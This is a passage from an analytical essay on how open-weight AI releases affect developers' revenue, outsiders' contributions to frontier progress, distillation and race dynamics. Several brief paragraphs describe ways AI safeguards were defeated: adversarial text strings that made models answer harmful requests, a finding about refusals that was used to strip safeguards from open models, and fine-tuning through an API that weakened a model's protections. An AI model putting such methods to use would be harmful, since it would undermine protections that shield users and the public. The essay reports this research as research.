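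Total revenue from upgrading falls much further, from $700 to $460. Suppose the developer spent $350 on its current model and the upgrade costs $300. Upgrading is still worthwhile because it adds $340. But the two models together cost $650 and bring in $460, so the developer loses $190. It would have made $50 if the open model hadn't improved. An investor who had foreseen this would not have paid for the first model. A newcomer with no model to sell also has to base its decision on total revenue, which has fallen to $460, so a good open model is more likely to deter new closed developers than to stop an existing one from upgrading.

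### Where the model is too simple

Taylor concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged, but she lists several things that could change this result, including competition among closed developers. She assumes a single closed developer, partly because companies with specialised models each have something like a monopoly.

But competition can make upgrading more attractive. Arrow also argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive company does, because the invention replaces the monopolist's existing profits. In a related theory that Philippe Aghion and co-authors developed in 2005, companies with similar technology innovate to escape competition, while companies far behind may give up because tough competition leaves them little to gain by catching up. The economists found that patenting in British industry rose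 with competition up to a point and then fell.

Models worth $2, $5 and $9 a day can also illustrate the escape from competition. Suppose two closed developers each have a model worth $5 a day, and the open model is worth $2. If they avoid a price war, they can charge $3 a day, the difference from the open model. Sharing the customer's business, each earns $150 over 100 days. A developer that upgrades to $9 can charge the $4 difference from its rival's model, even if the rival cuts its price to zero. It earns $400, a gain of $250. Now suppose a new open model is worth $5. Neither developer can charge for its old model, but one that upgrades still earns $400. The open release has increased the gain from an upgrade from $250 to $400.

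This effect occurs only if the developers had been avoiding price competition. If they had already cut their prices to zero, the gain from upgrading would have been $400 before the release too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete on quality every few months, so they probably already face too much competition for an open release to make a large difference in this way.

Open weights could also make training cheaper. If the upgrade in the 100-day example costs $370, the developer will cancel it when the gain falls to $340. But if studying the open model reduces the cost to $320, the upgrade is worthwhile again. A company behind the frontier can learn a lot this way, or start from the published weights. The leader already has a better model, so it probably saves much less.

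Closed developers may also save open ones money. Artzi points out that if open developers rely on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), closed developers are paying much of the open developers' costs. It would then be hard for an open model to overtake the closed models it was trained on, and a closed developer that cut its research would slow its open competitors as well.

Finally, a developer may be unable to afford an upgrade that would pay for itself. In the example, the current model's revenue falls from $300 to $120 once the open model improves. A developer that must fund training from revenue then couldn't afford a $300 upgrade, even though it would add $340. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to rely on investors, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source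 AI*. Investors care about total profit, so a fall in expected revenue could still reduce training budgets. This might take years, because founders and investors who expect their company to win will tolerate disappointing returns for a while.

### Which companies build models, and which give them away?

Taylor takes the open model as given, without explaining why anyone would publish it. Saint-Paul's *Information Sharing and Cumulative Innovation in Business Networks* finds that a company may benefit from sharing an invention if it expects other companies to improve it.

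Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, builds a model of AI companies on a similar idea. A company with a better model than the best open one can sell access to it or publish it. If it publishes, the model's quality rises in each period by

ψK_A + φK_−A,

where K_A is the computing that the company puts into using the model in its own applications, K_−A is the computing that outsiders put in, and ψ and φ measure how much each unit improves the model. If the company keeps the model closed, it gets only the first term. Habibi sets both ψ and φ to 0.5 in the basic version. A company that uses 10 units while outsiders use 40 would then gain 25 points of quality by publishing, but only 5 by staying closed.

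Companies with few applications gain little from outsiders' improvements, so they prefer to sell access. A company that owned nearly all the applications would get little help from outsiders. Companies in between have the most reason to publish their models, unless a model is so far ahead that selling access would earn more.

Habibi's model also predicts that both small and large companies may build new models when the best open model is mediocre, but only large ones will when it is very good. This fits the 100-day example, in which the fall in total revenue matters most to newcomers. A very good open model would probably reduce the number of developers more than it would slow progress at the frontier, since only large or very well-funded companies can afford frontier training.

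Habibi's data on 86 models fit the prediction about leads. A model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be published for each extra 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored out of 100. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies with similar models. These are correlations, but they suggest developers are more reluctant to give away models they could sell.

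The assumption that outsiders' use improves a model has less support. After Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, Habibi compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 programmers who worked on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the programmers', depending on the method and period. Other AI developments that spring may have contributed, but a smaller increase remained when Habibi ended the comparison before GPT-4's release in March. More activity on GitHub does not show that frontier models improved. If quality depends mainly on very large training runs, φ could be close to zero at the frontier. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) also estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs.

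Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a different customer, a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users. In the November 2026 version of the paper, a second developer arrives later with a competing model. The first developer's openness makes its model easier to adapt, but it also leaves behind public tools and knowledge that make switching easier. Experience with the first model makes staying cheaper. If the customer has done an amount Q₁ of adaptation, its experience divides the cost of continuing by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how useful that experience is. The first developer's openness, η, divides the cost of adapting the new model by 1 + η. With prices and everything else equal, the customer stays if

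kQ₁ ≥ η.

When experience is very useful, the developer charges a low fee at first so that customers adapt the model more and stay. Under the paper's assumptions, a law requiring full openness would make staying unattractive, so the developer would have no reason to keep its fee low. The fee could rise so far that customers adapted the model less than before, despite the greater openness. Xu and colleagues call the resulting loss of welfare an "openness trap" and find that it can disappear if experience with one model is useful for the next.

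As with Bostrom's general rule, the developer changes its behaviour because it expects less profit later. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed and leave out spending on research. Their result concerns how well companies adapt existing models, so it doesn't show whether frontier models improve faster or slower.

### What do customers still pay for?

In Taylor's model, a closed developer can't charge anything once a free model is equally good. But *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter and took over 95 per cent of revenue, at roughly six times the average price of open ones. Some customers paid for a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion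 across the whole market in 2025, though they extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handles less than 1 per cent of that market.

In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's explanations. Companies build tools around a closed model and would have to pay to rebuild them, and some worry about reliability or regulation. Others wrongly believe that using an open model would make their private data public. Benchmarks may also have overstated how good the open models were, as the comparison of public and private tests on LessWrong suggested. Whatever the reason, closed developers could still charge after open models appeared to have caught up, so Taylor's model probably exaggerates how quickly closed developers lose revenue.

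Many customers moved to open models in 2026. Open models' share of use among OpenRouter's American customers rose from 10 to 58 per cent in a year, according to The Indian Express. AT&T used open models for 20 per cent of its AI work in May and 40 per cent by September, and said it was saving up to 80 per cent on AI costs. On Databricks, a data platform for businesses, the open share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

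Spending has moved more slowly. Vercel runs a gateway that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives the gateway's figures for August, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, gives those for September. Each group's relative price is its share of spending divided by its share of tokens.

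| Marketplace and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 20% | about 4% | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | about 8 |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | about 8 |

The marketplaces have different customers, so the rise from six to eight may not reflect a real change. But there is no sign that open models have forced the average price of closed ones down to the same level. Customers seem to have moved cheap, routine work to open models while still paying for closed models on harder tasks. The saving is much smaller for the best open model, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model.

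Anthropic received at least 61 per cent of all spending through Vercel in every month from December to August, when its share was 64 per cent. Over the same period, open models grew from a small share of tokens to a majority. Anthropic's customers were still looking for savings. Claude Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2 to 4.9 per cent in a month, and more of its users moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper versions of their flagship models in September, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times article that describes a price war with Chinese competitors.

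Customers still pay for improvements, as we would expect from Taylor's formula for the gain from upgrading. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but two days after arriving on Vercel's gateway, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. A developer that stopped improving its models would lose these customers first.

Total revenue has grown rapidly. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September, compared with a little over $20 billion in 2025. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the exact figures are uncertain. In October, *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, but more slowly than before.

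This growth doesn't refute the appropriability argument, because revenue might have grown even faster without open models. Patience argues that open weights can limit prices without winning many customers, since a customer can demand a discount by threatening to switch. Market shares wouldn't show revenue lost this way. But the growth makes it hard to argue that open models have left the leading developers unable to pay for training.

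### Why Meta stopped publishing its best model

Habibi's theory offers an explanation for why Meta published Llama's weights through 2025. Meta had many products that could use a better model, and Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2023 that he didn't expect Llama to earn much in the near term. Llama also trailed the best closed models, so Meta gave up less by publishing it. In April 2026 Meta changed its policy and offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API.

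By late October, Meta had released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience describes as its first at the frontier, and, three days later, the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta earns no money directly from either and has no cloud business or sales force for large companies. In Taylor's terms, Meta has also improved the free alternative to its own product, since Muse Spark Open may be good enough for many of the customers Meta would need for Muse Wonder.

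OpenAI and Google also publish smaller models, gpt-oss and Gemma, while keeping their flagships closed. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) predict this pattern in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, as a model's initial performance rises, its developer can earn more by selling access and has less reason to publish it. Developers may also keep more capable models closed because they are more dangerous if people misuse them.

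*Open Weight Durability* doubts that a Chinese developer would keep publishing its best weights after taking the lead. The profit from selling access to a leading model also supports that doubt. If the developer stopped publishing them, customers would usually have to pay for the world's best model. Open models would limit what its developer could charge, but the developer would still earn something for being ahead.

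## Do outsiders' improvements to open models reach the frontier?

A developer that publishes its weights gives up revenue but, as Habibi assumes, may gain from outsiders' improvements. Closed developers can copy those improvements too. If enough of them reach the companies with the best models, open weights could speed up progress at the frontier even though open models trail it.

A university group might publish a new training technique, or programmers might write software that runs models more cheaply. Such software can also make training cheaper, because in reinforcement learning a model has to produce huge numbers of trial answers, which software scores so that it can adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Other programmers build agent tools, which let a model search the web or edit files and act on the results. The original developer can also study bug reports and fine-tuned versions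 before it trains a successor. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) listed companies' reasons for publishing weights, including brand, recruiting and attracting developers to "build on and accelerate the internals of a company's technology".

An outsider's improvement advances the frontier only if it still works on much larger models and the leading developers didn't already have it. Those developers employ large research teams and keep many of their findings secret, so outsiders may often be rediscovering them.

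### Stable Diffusion

People who think outsiders speed up progress often point to Stable Diffusion. It was not clearly the best image generator when Stability AI released it in August 2022, but within months outsiders had given it abilities that closed competitors lacked.

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. A pose or the layout of a room is hard to describe in words, so ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published in February 2023, lets the user supply a sketch or a stick figure as well. Zhang's team froze the original weights and made a trainable copy of part of the network, connected to the original through layers whose weights all start at zero. At first, therefore, the copy has no effect on the output. As training moves those weights away from zero, the copy learns to steer the picture towards the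 sketch without damaging what the original had learned. ControlNet depended on released weights, because no ordinary API would have let the team feed new signals into the middle of a network, and they probably couldn't have afforded to train an equally good image generator themselves.

Hobbyists also merged models. If one person had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on landscapes and another on portraits, someone else could average the two sets of weights, number by number, and often get a model that did both. This tends to work because both versions started from the same weights and fine-tuning hasn't changed them much. Meta later reported merging large language models, averaging versions of Llama 3 that it had trained with different data or settings. But the papers Meta cited for the idea all came out before Stable Diffusion, and a developer that averages its own models doesn't need anyone else's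 weights.

Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method of fine-tuning models with less compute, in June 2021. They tested it on language models including GPT-3, which Microsoft had licensed from OpenAI. Some people credit Stable Diffusion with LoRA, but Stable Diffusion came out fourteen months later.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, so that the model uses

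W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the two together contain only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Stable Diffusion's users contributed a lot of practical knowledge about LoRA. Simo Ryu, a programmer, adapted it to the model in December 2022. Hobbyists then worked out how many training pictures they needed, which layers to apply it to and how to combine several LoRAs in one image. Like LoRA, DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator what a particular person or dog looks like, came from a large company. Google researchers published it in August 2022 using the company's closed model Imagen, and outsiders rebuilt it on Stable Diffusion within weeks.

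There is less evidence that the leading companies have adopted outsiders' ideas. Several of Stable Diffusion's creators later founded Black Forest Labs, which in November 2024 released tools that use edges or depth to guide image generation, much as ControlNet does. Outside work thus seems to have influenced the original developers' later models. But OpenAI says that the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 doesn't use diffusion, so OpenAI can't simply have added ControlNet to it. Users can still give that model a sketch and ask for a matching picture. Even if ControlNet did influence closed image generators, better image generation does little to improve the reasoning and coding abilities that matter most at the frontier.

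### Tracing techniques in language models

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training, the long first stage of training, for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He labels seven as coming from academia and the rest from industry. Some of the seven, such as a 2014 method of programming graphics chips, are too old to have depended on released language models. Barnett left out later stages of training and closed models, so his list doesn't show how much outsiders contribute to the frontier. But many of the techniques on it spread through published papers, and nobody needed the inventor's weights to use them.

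FlashAttention, one of the seven, speeds up attention, an operation that nearly all language models use to compare each token in a text with the others. For 8,000 tokens, attention can produce a table of 64 million scores, which earlier software wrote to a chip's main memory and then read back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, found a way to process the table in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory. Their software keeps running totals instead of storing the whole table, so it computes the same result faster. Meta used FlashAttention in Llama 3, and OpenAI reported using it to train gpt-oss.

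*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats a method that is almost certainly FlashAttention as a modification of GPT-2 that needed the model's published weights. Dao's team tested FlashAttention on GPT-2, but they trained their copies from scratch to measure how much faster training became, which required only GPT-2's architecture.

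Direct preference optimisation (DPO) depended more on weights. To make a model more helpful, developers had usually trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the first model score well. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to do without the second model. For each pair of answers, their method adjusts the weights to increase

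log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − log[π(b)/π₀(b)],

where a is the answer people preferred and b the one they rejected. The model now gives an answer with probability π, and it gave that answer with probability π₀ before this training began. The expression grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Developing such a method requires calculating these probabilities and changing the weights, which the Stanford team did with GPT-2 and other small open models. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) cites DPO as an example of a breakthrough that open models allowed. Meta used DPO in Llama 3, and Miller and colleagues note that OpenAI later added DPO to the fine-tuning service it sells. This doesn't show that OpenAI uses DPO on its own best models, and developers have mostly relied on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

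An even clearer case of outsiders working with released weights is the effort to lengthen the text a model can read. Meta had trained the first LLaMA on passages of about 2,000 tokens, and it failed on anything much longer. In June 2023 hobbyists found they could raise this limit by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position. Bowen Peng and others developed this into a method called YaRN. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend V3 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss.

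Yet YaRN probably did little for the frontier. Meta's researchers published a similar idea in the same month as the hobbyists, and Barnett's table lists a related adjustment by Meta among the techniques behind Llama 3. Anthropic had already solved the problem by May 2023, when it offered a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens. The hobbyists probably did save open developers some time.

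Most agent tools have not needed released weights. ReAct, a widely copied method from 2022, has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as web searches. Researchers at Princeton and Google developed it using PaLM, a closed Google model. Auto-GPT, which set off a craze for agents in spring 2023, called GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. Programmers can build an agent around any model with an API, so they had good reason to choose the best one, which was closed.

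Software for running models depends less directly on open weights. vLLM, which a team from Berkeley released in 2023, stores a model's working memory in small blocks so that one chip can serve more users. The team could have measured most of the speed gain with random numbers as weights, but far fewer people would have written or improved such software without good models to run. In August 2024 xAI used a similar project, SGLang, to rebuild the software behind Grok 2, which was then closed. An xAI co-founder said that the smaller version of Grok 2 ran twice as fast as a result. The popularity of open models probably helped a company near the frontier in this case.

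Outsiders may find it harder to contribute in future. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques he studied with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many universities could obtain. But the computing used in such experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend in hardware continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will come from a group with about 1,000 H100s.

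### Cottier's case studies of GPT-3's successors

In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied nine language models broadly similar to GPT-3. He recorded which details, code, data and weights each developer had published, and estimated how much time each decision had saved other developers or added to their work. He used project histories and the views of people who had trained large models. His figures are still largely personal judgements, so he gave 90 per cent ranges.

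Cottier estimated that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group, two months (range one to six). It would have saved Meta, which had more engineers, only about two weeks on OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3. He also estimated that the release of OPT-175B and BLOOM, a similar open model, would lead to better performance on particular tasks half a month sooner (range zero to two months), because more people could experiment with prompts and fine-tuning.

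He didn't think open weights had significantly sped up the development of more advanced models. Open models comparable to GPT-3 arrived about two years after it, and by then Google and DeepMind had built better ones. He thought even a much earlier release would have made little difference, because developers were short of computing power and skilled staff, which other people's weights don't provide.

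The two-year delay has since shrunk to months. Outsiders also have more models to work with. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the numbers of open-weight models and of organisations releasing them have grown faster than their closed equivalents since 2023. Developers also now get much more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training. A university can experiment with reinforcement learning on an open model without paying for the pre-training.

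These changes make Cottier's conclusion less certain, but computing power is still scarce, which was probably the stronger part of his argument. The delay also matters less for techniques than for weights. GPT-2 was three years old when Dao's team tested FlashAttention on it, and the technique later worked in a version of Llama 3 about a thousand times larger. Outsiders could already discover useful techniques on old models in 2022, so giving them newer ones may not have increased their influence on the frontier by much.

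### What open developers get back

A developer might still learn enough from outsiders to justify publishing its model. Jamison and Yu looked for this effect in 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They counted how many outside developers built on each model on Hugging Face every month from July 2023 to October 2025. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running.

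In their economic model, a developer chooses how open to be, and outsiders then choose which model to build on. Leaving out a fixed effect for each developer and random variation, Jamison and Yu estimate the quality of the developer's next model, q′, as

q′ = 0.51q + 0.0005E + 0.034 ln S,

where q is the quality of the current model, E is the number of outside developers building on it and S is the size of the next model. A hundred more outside developers would therefore raise the next model's quality by 0.05. That is a lot when the average model scores about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average model had only about 24 outside developers, which would add 0.012.

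The figure of 0.0005 is uncertain. It comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The equation also has no term for the date. If models released later had both more outside developers and better successors, the figure would overstate outsiders' contribution by including general progress in AI.

Jamison and Yu's finding that short-run benefits cover less than half the cost of openness also depends on their assumptions. Nobody observed what openness cost these companies, so the two economists assume that each company chose the level of openness that suited it best, and they estimate the costs that would make those choices sensible. Short-run revenue is too small to cover these costs, so the rest has to come from future value. They also assume that openness creates future value only when outsiders help improve the company's next model.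 If Meta published Llama partly for prestige or to recruit researchers, their calculation would count those benefits as learning from outsiders.

The estimates are unstable. Jamison and Yu first assume that each outside developer is worth 2.5 units of revenue, but the next step of their calculation puts the value at about 0.03. They tried repeating the two steps until the values agreed, but this failed. Starting from 1 or 5 instead changed the estimates enormously, though short-run revenue still couldn't explain the companies' choices. The study is reasonable evidence that the companies expect some later benefit from openness, but much weaker evidence that the benefit consists of outsiders' improvements.

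One of its other results suggests that this kind of feedback is weakest for the best models. Greater openness attracted more outside developers to weak models, but the effect shrank as quality rose. Jamison and Yu estimate the effect as 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's quality. It reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43, and the best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that many outsiders can't afford the hardware to run and adapt the most capable models. If so, the models good enough for frontier developers to learn something new from may be too expensive for most outsiders to experiment on.

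### Which research needs the weights?

Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed the weights. For comparison, they looked at 137 papers that used closed models.

| What researchers did with the weights | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model | 67% | To a limited extent |
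| Examined its internal workings | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modified it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continued its pre-training on large amounts of new data | 8% | No |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | No |
| Tested it on different hardware | 1% | No |

Many papers did more than one of these things. Researchers using closed models almost always only sent them prompts. Miller and colleagues had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service normally accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, and researchers couldn't see how the weights changed.

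The figures don't measure how much of AI research depends on open weights, because the team excluded papers that only prompted an open model. They also don't show how much of the work helped improve frontier models. For example, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry and beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks, and Nvidia compressed a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion. Both results help people who want a cheap specialised model, but a company training the next flagship model may learn little from them.

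Academics contributed to 87 per cent of the papers and companies to half. Habibi likewise found that the rise in public code contributions after Meta released LLaMA came mainly from academics, with no clear change among industry researchers. Frontier developers can read what academics publish without publishing anything in return, so they can benefit from this work even if they never use an open model.

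### Does safety research gain more than capability research?

Supporters of open weights often argue that releases help safety research more than capability research. *Position* (2025), which argues that the law should require frontier developers to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used derivatives of LLaMA. It reports that several of the resulting tools later transferred to closed frontier models. This count means little without a similar one for capability research, which would probably be larger. Miller and colleagues didn't sort papers by purpose, but fine-tuning and compression, which researchers mostly use to make models better or cheaper, were together far more common than examining a model's internals.

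Safety research could still gain more in proportion to its size. Suppose that 60 of 100 safety papers need open weights, compared with 300 of 1,000 capability papers. Without open weights, safety research would lose 60 per cent of its papers and capability research 30 per cent, although capability research would lose five times as many papers.

It is reasonable to expect a difference in this direction because the people who advance the frontier mostly work for companies that have their own weights, while many safety researchers work at universities and non-profits. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to search for strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, so the team had found a weakness in closed models without access to their weights.

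But frontier companies employ safety researchers too. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used small open models to show that sparse autoencoders could separate a model's tangled internal signals into ones that people can interpret more easily. Anthropic published similar results from its own small model weeks later, and in 2024 it applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet. This research would probably have continued without open weights, though fewer outsiders could have checked or extended it. Some outside safety research doesn't need access to weights. Miller and colleagues describe a study that weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning the model on a handful of examples through OpenAI's API. So the claim is probably right about safety researchers outside the frontier companies, but nobody has established it for the whole field.

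Counting papers might not settle the matter, because many results belong to both kinds of research. DPO makes a model's answers better match people's preferences, which is one aim of safety research but also makes the model a better product. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether an open model refuses a harmful request depends largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. This finding helps explain how safeguards work, and people soon used it to remove them from open models.

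## Do open releases make rival developers move faster?

A leading developer can react to an open model's release even if it has no use for what outsiders build with the model. It might launch a product sooner than planned or buy more chips for its next training run. A government alarmed by another country's free model might spend more on AI. Any of these reactions could lead to the next frontier advance sooner.

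Developers that are behind can build on the published weights or train their own models on the outputs. This narrows the gap, but it doesn't improve the best systems unless a follower overtakes the leader. People often call all of this "race dynamics", although the gap can narrow without any developer working faster.

### How followers catch up

DeepSeek used both methods when it released R1 in January 2025. The company produced about 800,000 training examples, most of them with R1's help, and used them to fine-tune small open models from Alibaba and Meta. The small models became much better at mathematics and coding but remained weaker than R1.

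In 2026, however, most complaints about distillation concern closed models. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar (2026) reported a later accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so an American ban on open releases wouldn't have stopped these companies from copying it.

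ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power, IFP calculates that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months. Epoch AI found a similar gap, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

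The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because IFP had little evidence on distillation beyond a few results such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical that distillation matters much. Developers mostly use another company's model to process data they already have, and the benefit to the three companies that Anthropic accused seems to have varied a lot.

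ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. A developer that is a few months behind can buy older training data cheaply and copy techniques others have already tested. Published weights also help, but the best open models are mostly Chinese, so they probably help Chinese developers catch up with one another more than with OpenAI.

### Why a close race is harder to pause

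Bostrom expected more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He was more worried that it would make the race between developers closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build something near the state of the art.

In his example, a developer has finished a very powerful system but needs another six months to build and test ways to control it. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead may have to choose between skipping the work and letting a less careful competitor overtake it. The more competitors are close behind, the more likely at least one will refuse to wait. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem, since a competitor can leave it out.

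Openness could therefore bring powerful AI sooner even if nobody works faster, because the leading developer cancels a pause it would otherwise have taken. Cancelling a six-month pause would bring powerful AI six months sooner, compared with three days in the earlier example of researchers getting early access to an open model.

Publishing weights narrows the gaps between developers less than the openness Bostrom had in mind, because training a better model still takes enormous computing power. The effect also depends on who publishes. If the second-place developer releases its weights, those in third and fourth place can catch up with it, but the leader is as far ahead as before.

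### Which developers have a reason to publish?

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, use game theory to explain who publishes. In their model, each developer cares only about its distance from its best rival. Developer i would reach position d_i by its own efforts. Publishing adds δ_i to that position, through outsiders' improvements and easier recruitment. It also adds Δ_ij to the position of each rival j, which can study the model and build on it. If a_i is 1 when developer i publishes and 0 when it doesn't, its final position is

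μ_i = d_i + δ_i a_i + Σ Δ_ji a_j,

where the sum covers all its rivals. Its payoff is μ_i minus the position of its best rival.

Suppose there are only two developers, a leader at 100 and a follower at 80, and each would gain 5 by publishing its model. The follower's weaker model would help the leader by only 1, while the leader's model would help the follower by 15.

| Who publishes | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
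|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Follower only | 101 | 85 | 16 |
| Leader only | 105 | 95 | 10 |
| Both | 106 | 100 | 6 |

Regardless of what the other does, the follower narrows the gap by publishing its models and the leader keeps a larger gap by staying closed. The stable outcome is that only the follower publishes, much as Moonshot and Z.ai published their best models in 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs closed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) likewise describes Chinese developers as "fast followers" that have given up revenue in return for trust and worldwide use.

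Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that trailing developers have more reason to publish. In a two-player game, though, trailing alone doesn't give a developer more reason to publish. The starting positions cancel out, so a developer publishes if its own gain from publishing (δ_i) is greater than its rival's (Δ_ij). The follower publishes in their example because a strong developer can learn little from a weak model. That assumption is plausible, but they don't test it.

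With more players in the model, their ranking also matters. Moonshot could help Z.ai enormously without lowering its own payoff, as long as Z.ai stayed behind OpenAI, because Moonshot would compare itself only with OpenAI. In reality, the two Chinese companies compete for customers and investors, so Moonshot has more to lose than in the model.

The model can't show how fast AI improves. It fixes the progress that each developer makes by itself, so no developer can hire more researchers or start a training run early because a rival has published. Mladenovic and colleagues also don't estimate any of the gains for real companies. They state that a stable outcome maximises total progress (the sum of all positions), but the example contradicts this. The positions add up to 186 when only the follower publishes and 206 when both do.

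### Would governments race harder than companies?

In Taylor's model, open models can make racing less attractive to companies. A commenter on Taylor's post argued that a government might react in the opposite way. For example, the Chinese government might think its developers are too far behind to catch up, and so spend its money on other ways of protecting the country from foreign AI. If an American company then published a strong model, Chinese researchers could learn from it and get close to the state of the art, and the government might decide that catching up was worth paying for after all.

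Another participant replied that this could equally happen to a company that was behind. The first participant answered that an open model makes it easier for that company to train a closed model, but also makes the closed model less profitable. A government that wants AI for its army has much less reason to care about profit. Asked why a government's aims would be so different, the participant suggested that it might expect that the first country would get far enough ahead to win every later economic or military contest.

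If a government thinks this way, a small improvement in its chances can justify a lot of spending. Suppose it values winning at $1 trillion and a serious attempt costs $50 billion. With a 2 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth $20 billion, less than it costs, so the government won't try. If an open model raises the chance to 10 per cent, the attempt is worth $100 billion, twice what it costs.

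But other countries can download the same model, which makes it harder for any of them to get far ahead. Losing would also be less frightening if the winner's model were likely to become public soon. So the argument applies best to a country that has almost given up and then gets a model good enough to persuade it to keep competing. It describes China in 2023 better than China in 2026, when Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models themselves.

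There is little evidence that open releases have led governments to spend much more on frontier training. President Trump called DeepSeek R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and in July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American open-weight models, partly because they could become the standard other countries build on. But the plan mainly proposed better access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and it included no large budget for frontier training. China's $8 billion national AI fund dates from 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out.

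### What rivals did after DeepSeek R1

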